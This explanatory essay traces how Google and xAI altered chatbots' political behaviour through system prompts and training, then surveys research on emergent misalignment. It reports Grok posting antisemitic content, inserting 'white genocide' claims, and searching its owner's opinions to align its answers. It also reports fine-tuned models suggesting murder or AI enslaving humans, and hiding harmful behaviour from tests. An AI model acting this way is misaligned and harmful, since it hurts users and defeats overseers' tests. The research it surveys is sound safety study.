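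The refusals support the critics better than the images of soldiers do, because a rule that only adds variety would not make a chatbot refuse to draw a white man. But Albergotti found that OpenAI's DALL-E also refused to draw a beautiful white model, and when he asked for a beautiful Black model, it drew people who were not Black. Safety training that treats any mention of "white people" as a warning sign of racism could produce such refusals without anyone intending them.

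Some critics also pointed to Gemini's written answers, and *The Gemini Incident Continues* describes how attention moved to the text model after the pictures disappeared. Brin admitted that Google did not know why the model "leans left in many cases". The lean is weak evidence of a deliberate choice by Google, because Rozado had found a similar one in almost every chatbot he tested that winter, including Musk's Grok.

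The historical pictures look much more like the result of a badly scoped rule than a deliberate message. It is hard to think of a political motive for making Nazi soldiers look diverse, but a rule that adds variety to every group of people would do so automatically. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers. This could reflect a shared political outlook, but both companies also had the same type of biased model and the same easy way to correct it. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the people responsible at Google probably hadn't been given the resources to do the work properly in the time available.

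Google's leaders blamed the execution too. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said the company had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly". Pichai told staff in a memo that NPR (2024) reviewed that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". Both men had an interest in calling it a mistake, so their statements are weaker evidence than the images.

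On balance, Google chose to vary race and gender, but there is no good evidence that it chose to falsify history. The refusals are harder to judge because Raghavan's post did not include the exact instructions, which would show whether Google had told Gemini to treat requests for white people differently.

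## February to June 2025: xAI edits Grok's instructions

xAI's changes to Grok in the first half of 2025 are easier to follow than Google's changes to Gemini, because users got the chatbot to display parts of its system prompt, and xAI confirmed two of the changes they complained about. The changes had different purposes, and only some were attempts to remove a slant.

### February: an instruction to ignore certain sources

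xAI released Grok 3 in the week of 17 February 2025. Users soon shared screenshots in which it answered that Trump or Musk deserved the death penalty. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) describes the company's quick fix, a line in the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on the subject. Few developers of any politics would have wanted to keep that answer. The line blocked a topic and left the model's opinions as they were.

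On 23 February, users reported another new line, this time in Grok's instructions for web search: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

The line only partly worked. Euronews (2025) describes a conversation in which a user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to show its instructions. Grok replied that it lacked the data to name anyone definitively but that Musk was "a notable contender", and it also displayed the line. The line restricted which web pages Grok could use, but Grok had presumably also learned about Musk's reputation in training.

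xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports, he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved. Euronews checked the reversal by asking Grok the question again, and the answer was "Elon Musk" without qualification.

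The wording suggests that the line was there to protect two people. It excluded a single conclusion about two named men, one of whom owned the company, however good the evidence for it. An instruction meant to correct slanted sources might instead have told Grok to rely less on partisan outlets of either side. The employee's motive is less certain, since the account of it comes from Babuschkin, who had an interest in making the change look like an innocent mistake.

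On 13 April, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer gave the old answer and instead called the biggest source of misinformation difficult to identify, even when the reporter rephrased the question. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of a deliberate change. That is plausible, but the motive is unclear, since a general attempt to make Grok more careful about accusing individuals could have produced the same answer.

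### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. For several hours that day, Grok responded to questions about baseball, cartoons and public health insurance with remarks about "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans, particularly farmers, are the victims of a campaign of extermination. South African courts have rejected the claim, and official data show that attacks on farms are part of wider crime. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that when users complained, Grok apologized and then said more about South Africa. Many of the replies were deleted.

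xAI explained itself the next day in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. An "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, and had bypassed the usual review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible, publish the wording or say how the change had escaped review.

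The purpose of the instruction remains unknown. Whoever wrote it may have thought Grok's earlier answers on South Africa were slanted, but xAI described an instruction that prescribed a response, which is different from asking for balance. VentureBeat considered whether it was a political stunt, the work of a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment. Many people suspected Musk, though the evidence is circumstantial. He grew up in South Africa and, as Platformer notes, often shares similar claims, and the Trump administration had admitted dozens of white South Africans as refugees that week.

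Grok's own explanations add little. In one post it blamed a rogue employee, but *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that it told Fortune the instruction came from its "creators at xAI". A chatbot can sometimes repeat its system prompt accurately, but it can't identify who wrote the prompt, and Grok could also read the speculation on X.

In mid-May Grok also posted that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI's statement mentioned only one political topic, so it is unclear whether the same modification caused this post.

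### How an instruction on one subject reaches others

The Princeton professor Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it presented as the new instruction. Landymore reports in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* that the text told Grok to accept the narrative of white genocide as real and to reflect this in its responses "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that Grok might have made the text up.

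A baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, the Baltimore Orioles player. Grok received the question at the end of one continuous text that began with the system prompt, including the paragraph on South Africa. The model predicted each word of its reply from all of that text and the words it had already written. No separate step checked beforehand whether the paragraph on South Africa was relevant to baseball.

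404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* prints the reply, which began normally with a figure for Henderson's season. With an ordinary prompt, the chance of a sentence about South Africa coming next would have been close to zero. The added paragraph made one much more likely, because training had taught the model to act on whatever the operator puts in the system prompt. Grok's next sentence opened with "Regarding the South African context", although the podcast hadn't asked about it. That opening made a passage about attacks on farmers the natural continuation.

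An instruction that began "if a user asks about South African farms" would probably have shown up in Grok's replies much less often. Google's rule for varying the people in Gemini's pictures apparently also lacked a suitable condition. Even with a condition, a model may not apply an instruction as intended. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, points out in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts.

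The change controlled which subject Grok raised much better than what it concluded. Grok ended its reply to the podcast by noting that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide. If the text Tufekci obtained is roughly right, Grok brought up the subject as instructed and then contradicted the view it was supposed to promote.

Before xAI published its statement, outsiders disagreed about how Grok had been changed. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that the system prompt was the likely cause, because a subtler change to the model's weights would take longer and affect only relevant questions. He was right about the time, but changes to a model's internals can also affect unrelated answers. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech noted that fine-tuning can make a model apply a new pattern too widely. In 2024, Anthropic amplified the parts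 of Claude's network that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, which produced a version that mentioned the bridge constantly.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suspected that a separate program searched X and gave Grok a slanted "Post Analysis" before it answered. xAI's statement and the abrupt start and end of the replies fit best with a changed prompt. But the mechanism Fraser suspected would work much the same way, because the analysis would also be part of the text Grok reads.

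### Attempts to correct a slant

Around the same time, xAI made a change that looks more like an attempt to remove a slant. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that xAI updated Grok's prompt in about May to warn against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media. This is defensible as general advice, since a chatbot that relies on slanted sources will give slanted answers. However, a warning about mainstream sources alone doesn't address slant from other sources, including the X posts that Grok also reads.

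Outsiders can judge such lines only if the published prompt matches the one in use, and xAI's did not always match. In July, Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, noticed that xAI had partly blamed that month's antisemitic posts on a line missing from the history of its published prompts.

Grok's politics also depend on its training, about which much less is public. xAI employs "AI tutors" to label and assess data for the model, a team that Futurism put at about 1,500 workers and contractors. In February 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had instructed the tutors to be wary of "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to a summary by Musk Watch. This is the main public evidence that xAI tried to change Grok's politics through training as well as prompts, apparently to remove what it saw as a slant.

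Guidance like this can change a model through preference training. Suppose a tutor watching for "woke ideology" compares two equally accurate answers about university admissions, one of which uses the vocabulary of social justice. The tutor will probably score that one lower, and thousands of similar scores will make such wording rarer. The model's answers may become more neutral if tutors interpret the phrase to mean slogans, but if they mark down any mention of racial discrimination, the training will replace one slant with another. The two reported phrases do not show which outcome xAI wanted, or whether it also warned tutors about slant to the right.

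The effect of the guidance is hard to judge because nobody outside xAI can compare Grok with a version trained without it, which might have leaned further left. The tutors had clearly not made the model agree with its owner, though, since Grok 3 named Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation in the same month as the Business Insider report.

### June: the plan to rewrite the training data

On 17 June, an X user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadlier. It added that left-wing violence was rising and that biased reporting might distort the picture. Musk called the answer "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it.

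Gizmodo's *Elon Says He’s Working to ‘Fix’ Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) reports that when another user asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, Grok repeated its claim. It cited academic and think-tank research, with figures of 267 right-wing incidents and 91 deaths against 66 left-wing incidents and 19 deaths. Gold's *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot* notes that Grok had also cited government sources. Grok acknowledged that counts of political violence depend on the definition. But if the figures are about right, its answer was accurate, and reversing it would have made Grok less truthful without making it more neutral.

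Musk's complaints about sources had a better basis, at least at first. In a post quoted by Musk Watch, he told Grok "Your sourcing is terrible" because it had relied on Media Matters and Rolling Stone, and he promised an update that week. Media Matters is a progressive campaign group, and a chatbot that relied on it alone would be slanted. Musk was also suing the group at the time, so he had a personal reason to want it excluded. Harrison Dupré, in *Why Elon Musk Is Furious and Publicly Raging at His Own AI*, describes a similar outburst after Grok called The Atlantic and the BBC credible. Excluding outlets as broadly trusted as the BBC would go well beyond correcting for partisan sources.

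On 21 June, Musk announced a much more ambitious plan, described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. An upcoming model, Grok 3.5 or perhaps Grok 4, would first rewrite the whole corpus, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain the model on the corrected version. Musk said that models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage". He also asked users to send in "divisive facts" for the training, meaning statements that were politically incorrect but true.

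Unlike a prompt, this plan would change the pretraining data, where Ceron's team found that the lean begins. But Grok would do the rewriting, and judging by its answers in June, it would leave unchanged a newspaper's report that right-wing attackers had killed more people than left-wing ones since 2016. To get a different result, xAI would have to tell Grok which claims to treat as errors, and the new corpus would then contain the company's opinions on those points. Asking the public to choose those claims isn't safe either. Among the "divisive facts" that users sent in, Czopek found claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

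Musk said he wanted to remove errors and the influence of the press, which would count as removing a slant. But he announced the plan four days after Grok had contradicted him with evidence, so it is hard to distinguish this aim from a desire for a chatbot that agreed with him.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, only 18 days after the announcement. That is too little time to rewrite a corpus and pretrain a large model on it, so Grok 4 was probably not a test of the plan unless the work had begun much earlier. In the meantime xAI had gone back to the quicker method, and in early July it added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

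## July 2025: Grok's antisemitic posts and the rival explanations

On 8 July 2025, the Grok account on X praised Adolf Hitler, repeated stereotypes about Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. xAI blamed old instructions that a code update had accidentally restored. Musk blamed users for manipulating the chatbot, and many journalists blamed new instructions that xAI had published two days earlier.

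### From the announcement to the apology

On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. On Sunday, xAI changed the prompt it publishes on GitHub. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* highlighted two new lines in the prompt. They instructed Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated.

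Users soon noticed openly partisan answers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing. Grok said yes, arguing that their policies raise taxes and make people dependent on the government, and it cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Asked the same question about Republicans, Grok said no and praised their tax cuts, though it warned of overreach. The two answers clearly favour the right, but they are only one example.

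According to xAI, a code update changed the Grok account's instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. The worst posts followed on Tuesday. An X account under the name Cindy Steinberg had celebrated the deaths of "white kids" in floods in Texas. Tufekci (2025) explains in a New York Times column that the account was a fake created to stir up outrage. Grok pointed to the surname and added "every damn time". When users asked what it meant, it replied with stereotypes about Jews. Another user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. In other threads it wrote violent rape stories. NPR cites reports that Turkey blocked some access to Grok and that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

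xAI disabled the account at about 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday, some 16 hours after the update. That evening it announced that it was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It also deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. It released Grok 4 the next day, and late on Friday 11 July it apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and explained what had gone wrong.

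### xAI's explanation

xAI (2025) said the update had added to Grok's prompt eleven old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. It said these instructions made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, and that the underlying language model was not the cause.

To find out which instructions were responsible, xAI used ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It did not publish the details, but the usual procedure would be to repeatedly give Grok one of the threads from 8 July with all the instructions in place and count the hateful replies. The engineers would then delete one line, repeat the test and see whether the count fell.

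xAI blamed three lines. One described Grok as telling it like it is, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its response. The remaining line told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post already said.

The Steinberg thread shows how these lines could work together. A chatbot might normally call the post cruel or say that it could not identify the person. People on X rarely reply like that, so the instruction to write like a human made such an answer less likely and an insult more likely. The same line discouraged Grok from simply repeating that someone had celebrated children's deaths, so it needed something new to add, and the surname was available. Antisemites online already used "every damn time" as a stock comment on Jewish names.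 The line about political correctness probably weakened the effect of the training that normally keeps such comments out of a chatbot's replies.

The instruction to match the tone then made matters worse, because Grok read its own earlier posts in the thread before writing each new one. By the time a user asked about historical figures, the thread already contained antisemitic remarks, some of them Grok's own, so a reply in the same tone could be more extreme than anything Grok would have written at the start. xAI described this effect when it said the lines had reinforced leanings users had already triggered. Mowshowitz noted that Grok told a Jewish user it opposed genocidal "solutions", as one would expect from a chatbot that mirrors its user.

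Two of the three lines do not mention politics. Someone checking the prompt for political bias would probably have worried more about another old instruction, which called Grok "maximally based", but xAI did not name it as a cause.

Some outside evidence supports xAI's explanation. Mowshowitz wrote at the time that, by all reports, only Grok's public account had gone wrong, while people who used Grok privately had no such trouble. Both probably ran on the same model, in which case the model alone cannot explain the difference. At least part of the restored text was also old. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a report from May, quotes that text's description of Grok as "extremely skeptical".

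But much of the account is impossible to check. xAI did not publish its test results. Even if removing a line made hateful replies rarer, this would show only that the line contributed in combination with this model and the other instructions. Grok's recovery does not identify the cause either, because within a few days xAI deleted the old instructions, removed the "politically incorrect" line and announced a block on hate speech. The line about offending people was the one missing from the published prompts, so outsiders cannot tell when xAI first used it or why it stopped. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically instead of by hand.

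xAI's first response had also pointed in a different direction. On 8 July it said that feedback from X users allowed it to "update the model where training could be improved", and three days later it said that the model was not at fault. Mowshowitz suspected that recent fine-tuning had contributed.

### Two sets of instructions

Many writers confuse the lines xAI published on 6 July with the old instructions it later blamed for the antisemitic posts, partly because both mention political correctness.

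| | Lines published on 6 July | Old instructions |
|---|---|---|
| How they reached Grok | xAI added them deliberately | A code update restored them by accident, according to xAI |
| In force from | The weekend of 5–6 July | About 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July |
| On political correctness | Do not avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Do not be afraid to offend politically correct people |
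| On the media | Assume that subjective viewpoints are biased | Do not blindly defer to the mainstream |
| On tone | Nothing in the two new lines | Match the post and reply like a human |
| Public record | On GitHub | The line about offending people never appeared there |

The published line on political correctness requires evidence for the claims Grok makes, while the old line is about how Grok treats people and does not require evidence.

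It was reasonable at first to suspect the published line. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who noticed on 8 July that xAI had deleted the line and suggested it might have caused the posts. Tufekci's column presents it as the cause. Even after xAI published its explanation, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* attributed the line's wording to the old instructions.

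The timing counts against the published line as the main cause. xAI added it on Sunday, but Grok praised Hitler on Tuesday, after the old instructions had come back. Mowshowitz, who wrote before xAI's explanation appeared, also doubted the line could have had such a large effect by itself. He was confident it would not have done so in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, though he did not report a test.

But xAI's account cannot explain an answer that Grok gave over the weekend, before the code update brought the instructions back on Monday night. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes the thread, in which a user asked what might spoil films for some viewers. Grok mentioned "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity" in Hollywood. When a user asked whether a particular group was behind this, Grok said yes, named Jewish executives and claimed they dominated the major studios. NBC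 News had found an answer from before Musk's announced improvement in which Grok criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood. These two answers cannot establish a trend, since Grok's replies vary and the user's question in the weekend thread was leading.

Something else had therefore probably changed, possibly the published lines. Mowshowitz also quotes an X user, Wyatt Walls, who noticed that xAI had removed lines telling Grok to be careful with X posts and search results. Without them, Grok would have been more likely to treat a hostile post as a reliable source. xAI may also have made unpublished changes. Musk announced the improvement on Friday, but the new lines appeared on Sunday, so either xAI published them late or he was referring to something else.

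Cooper (2025) asked why an effort to make Grok less "woke" would turn it into MechaHitler rather than an ordinary conservative. Mowshowitz suggested that if a model treats the hints in extremist posts as true and has instructions to state unwelcome conclusions openly, it will write what those posts only implied, then continue as the kind of person who writes such things would. He also quoted a pseudonymous commentator, Roon, who argued that a prompt can push a model to the right but leaves it full of contradictions, because its general outlook is too deeply ingrained. Roon thought a coherent change would take careful fine-tuning on thousands of tasteful answers to touchy questions. Neither Mowshowitz nor Roon tested these ideas on Grok.

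Most likely, deliberate changes around the weekend made Grok more partisan and more receptive to antisemitic claims, and the old instructions then led it to praise Hitler openly. If so, the attempt to correct Grok's slant had already overshot before the accident.

### Did users manipulate Grok?

On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that he later blamed "a system prompt regression", meaning a return to an earlier, worse version, which let people manipulate Grok into "saying crazy things".

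Users did try to elicit such posts. The Steinberg account was a provocation, and the question about a historical figure strongly suggested the answer "Hitler". NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. The name "MechaHitler" also seems to have come from a trick question, although Mowshowitz thought the trick would not have worked on any other chatbot. He also warned that users can hide instructions in their messages to Grok, so a screenshot may not show everything that led to a reply.

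Manipulation doesn't fully explain the posts, though. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) says that Grok made some of the Nazi references unprompted. Judging by the posts NPR describes, Grok also remarked on the surname in the Steinberg thread before users asked about it.

Musk's claim is mostly compatible with xAI's explanation, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread gives hostile users a good deal of control over the reply. Musk's claim is less convincing as an excuse, because the account exists to reply to strangers on X and the risk was well known. In 2016, Twitter users baited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into praising Hitler within a day of its release.

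xAI said that it tests the account's prompt against the range of people who use X, but it did not explain why those tests had failed to prevent the incident. The Independent's *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation from 2026, reports allegations that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. The sources were mostly anonymous, but a team that small would have struggled to test every change. After the incident in May, xAI had also promised to monitor Grok around the clock. By its own account it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, so at least three hours passed before it disabled the account.

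### The "politically incorrect" line returns

xAI had just removed a line from Grok 3's system prompt that permitted politically incorrect claims, but Grok 4's prompt included it. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, got the new model to repeat its prompt and was surprised to find the line there. xAI did not explain why, but keeping the line is consistent with the company's claim that other instructions had caused the posts.

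After the apology, xAI published a stricter prompt. According to The Decoder, it required politically incorrect claims to rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It also required Grok to assume bias in the opinions of X users, whom the earlier instructions had left out, as well as in those of the media. When a question was political and subjective, Grok could ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a particular format.

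Reports conflict about whether the line stayed in Grok's prompts when xAI changed them again on 15 July. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it in the prompts on GitHub, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* said that xAI seemed to have removed it. xAI kept more than one prompt file for Grok, so the two reports may describe different files. MediaPost's is probably more reliable because it quotes the line. The New York Times found in tests that the updates up to 11 July had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

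### Grok 4 searches for its owner's opinions

Users soon found a new problem in Grok 4, which sometimes looked up Musk's opinion when they asked for its own on a controversial subject. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can run searches along the way. Willison asked which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and told it to answer in one word. Grok first wrote that it had no personal opinions. It then searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, wrote that it was checking whether his views "guide the answer", and replied "Israel".

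This did not happen every time. Willison also describes a case in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". But other people reproduced the behaviour. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the conflict, 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer concerned Musk. The news site TechCrunch got similar results on several other controversial topics. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

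The system prompt did not mention Musk and told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it checked Musk's views when a user asked for an opinion it did not have. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* supports this by quoting a step in which Grok wrote that it was considering "alignment with Elon Musk's view" because xAI had built it.

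Willison also changed "who do you support" to "who should one support". Instead of giving the one-word answer he had asked for, Grok ran five searches and produced a long table of arguments for both sides. Its response therefore seems to have depended on whether it was asked for its own view, although Willison described only one attempt with the new wording. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that the model had searched for what Musk or xAI might have said in order "to align itself with the company".

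Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. That seems right, since a company that secretly wanted Grok to copy Musk would be unlikely to show users the searches. Training could still have encouraged it, and The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* notes that xAI had not published a technical explanation of the model. Grok had been instructed to distrust opinions in the media, yet it was taking some of its own opinions from Musk. The instruction did not prevent the searches, though no evidence shows that it caused them.

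xAI tried to correct this with further instructions. A comment that it had added to the prompt by 13 July said that adopting Musk's public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model" was on its way. xAI evidently did not expect the prompt to solve the problem completely. Two days later it added a line telling Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

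### The incident comes back through search

The other fault appeared when users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It did not have one, so it searched the web. xAI said the search found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". BusinessGhana reports that Grok then gave its surname as "Hitler".

The meme had resurfaced through Grok's web searches. After Grok's posts of 8 July, people shared screenshots and jokes, and news sites published articles. xAI could delete the original posts but not all this material. When Grok 4 was released a day later, a search for its surname returned little else, because nobody had previously had a reason to write about a chatbot's surname. Grok treated the meme as information about itself and repeated it in answer to a harmless question, without the old instructions or a hostile thread. Users could then share the new answer, adding to the material that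 later searches could return.

xAI's remedy was to tell Grok that outside sources about its identity, behaviour or preferences "cannot be trusted", and that it should avoid searching when users asked about them. Willison (2025) records that xAI later added the words "even when asked" to this instruction, presumably because users could still get the old result by telling Grok to search.

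## 2025: narrow training is found to change a model's whole character

About five months before Grok praised Hitler, researchers reported that an OpenAI model had praised Nazi ideology after they trained it on computer code. The code had nothing to do with politics, and the researchers had not intended this result. After July, their finding became a popular explanation for what had happened to Grok.

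### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which the researchers first made public in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer read, change and run the copy. The users had not asked for anything insecure, and the answers contained only code, with no warning.

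On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The team then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about her husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. It suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines that could make them woozy. Other answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. A judge model scored the answers for harm, and the team discarded incoherent ones. GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20% of the time after the training and never before it. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

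Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Unlike a model whose safeguards have been removed, the model usually still refused openly harmful requests. The percentages come from eight questions chosen to bring out such behaviour, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see it.

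The team compared the model with three others. They trained one on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but in its examples the users explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. None of the three became broadly harmful in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because only the reason for writing the code had changed. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers. An assistant looks malicious when it hides a flaw from an unsuspecting user, but not when it helps a teacher.

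*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the classroom comparison with test questions that resembled the training data, including a remark that the answer was for a class. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 7.1% of these questions, though it had given almost none to the plain questions. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 0.3%. Including an innocent reason in the training data therefore protected GPT-4o but partly hid the problem in GPT-4.1.

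The original study had already found that models gave more harmful answers when prompts resembled their training data. The insecure-code models did so when the team asked for answers in Python code, and this included some models that had looked normal before. The team also trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences that another copy of the model had written after being told to be evil. They left that instruction out of the training data, but numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often. The resulting model gave the most harmful answers when questions had the same format as the number tasks.

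Base models can develop the problem too, so it is not just a side effect of the training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the effect did not require training on code. They fine-tuned the model on wrong advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and correct advice had no effect.

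As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Wang's team used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that breaks these lists down into features. Each feature is a pattern that tends to become active on a certain kind of text. The team gave GPT-4o the same 44 prompts before and after the bad training and compared the activity of 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 candidates from the features whose activity had risen most and adjusted each of them by hand. If h is the model's list of activations and d is the direction of a feature, the adjustment is

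h′ = h + αd

A positive α makes the feature more active and a negative α makes it less active.

This left ten features with a strong influence on harmful answers. The team called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. A persona is a consistent character that a model appears to adopt, with its own tone and opinions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) shows some of the texts that activated this feature most, including a transcript in which German airmen laugh about attacking civilians during the Second World War. Increasing the feature's activity made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. Decreasing it almost completely suppressed the insecure-code model's harmful answers, but worked less well on the model trained on bad legal advice. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm.

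Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned how malicious people talk from novels, transcripts and web forums during pretraining. In their account, fine-tuning can make bad advice about cars more probable by making the features of such characters more active. These features affect answers on every subject, so the advice about money gets worse too. Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code experiment, prefers a similar explanation. He told Qureshi in an interview that fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's conception of the character it is playing.

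The adjustments are better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the model's behaviour directly. They are also crude, and the team limited their strength because strong adjustments made some answers incoherent. The features' names are people's interpretations of the texts that activate them. Malicious features also explain only part of the change, since OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that bad training weakens other features, and that reactivating some of these can restore good behaviour.

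### Repairing the model

Wang's team found the damage easy to repair. After they fine-tuned the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were harmful. The same amount of correct health advice brought the figure down to 0.5%, even though the original problem had come from code. They warned that other kinds of bad behaviour might be harder to remove.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how general such quick repairs are. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. As few as 40 safe examples seemed to stop the model's harmful behavior, which did not return after another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further risky advice could make the model harmful again.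 They studied one model, mainly with one kind of data, so this does not overturn OpenAI's result, but it does show that the effect of a superficial difference between two datasets can be mistaken for a change of character.

A model may also pass a test without being fully repaired. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. It answered the usual questions almost perfectly, but when the prompt asked for answers in a programming format, about 0.4% were harmful. The difference was far larger when they mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time normally and 22.3% of the time in the programming format.

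A developer who diluted a few bad examples with good ones could therefore release a faulty model that had passed its tests. Monitoring the features might help. In Wang's experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still passed the usual test.

### Why the broad change wins

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could learn to be harmful in general. Both would fit the training examples, but the narrow lesson seems more natural. Most experts surveyed before the results were public failed to predict the broad effect, so they evidently expected something closer to the narrow one.

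Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, compared the two solutions directly. To get a model that was harmful only in the narrow domain, they had to add a penalty to the training. In its general form, this kind of training minimises

L = L(examples) + λ · KL(new model, original model)

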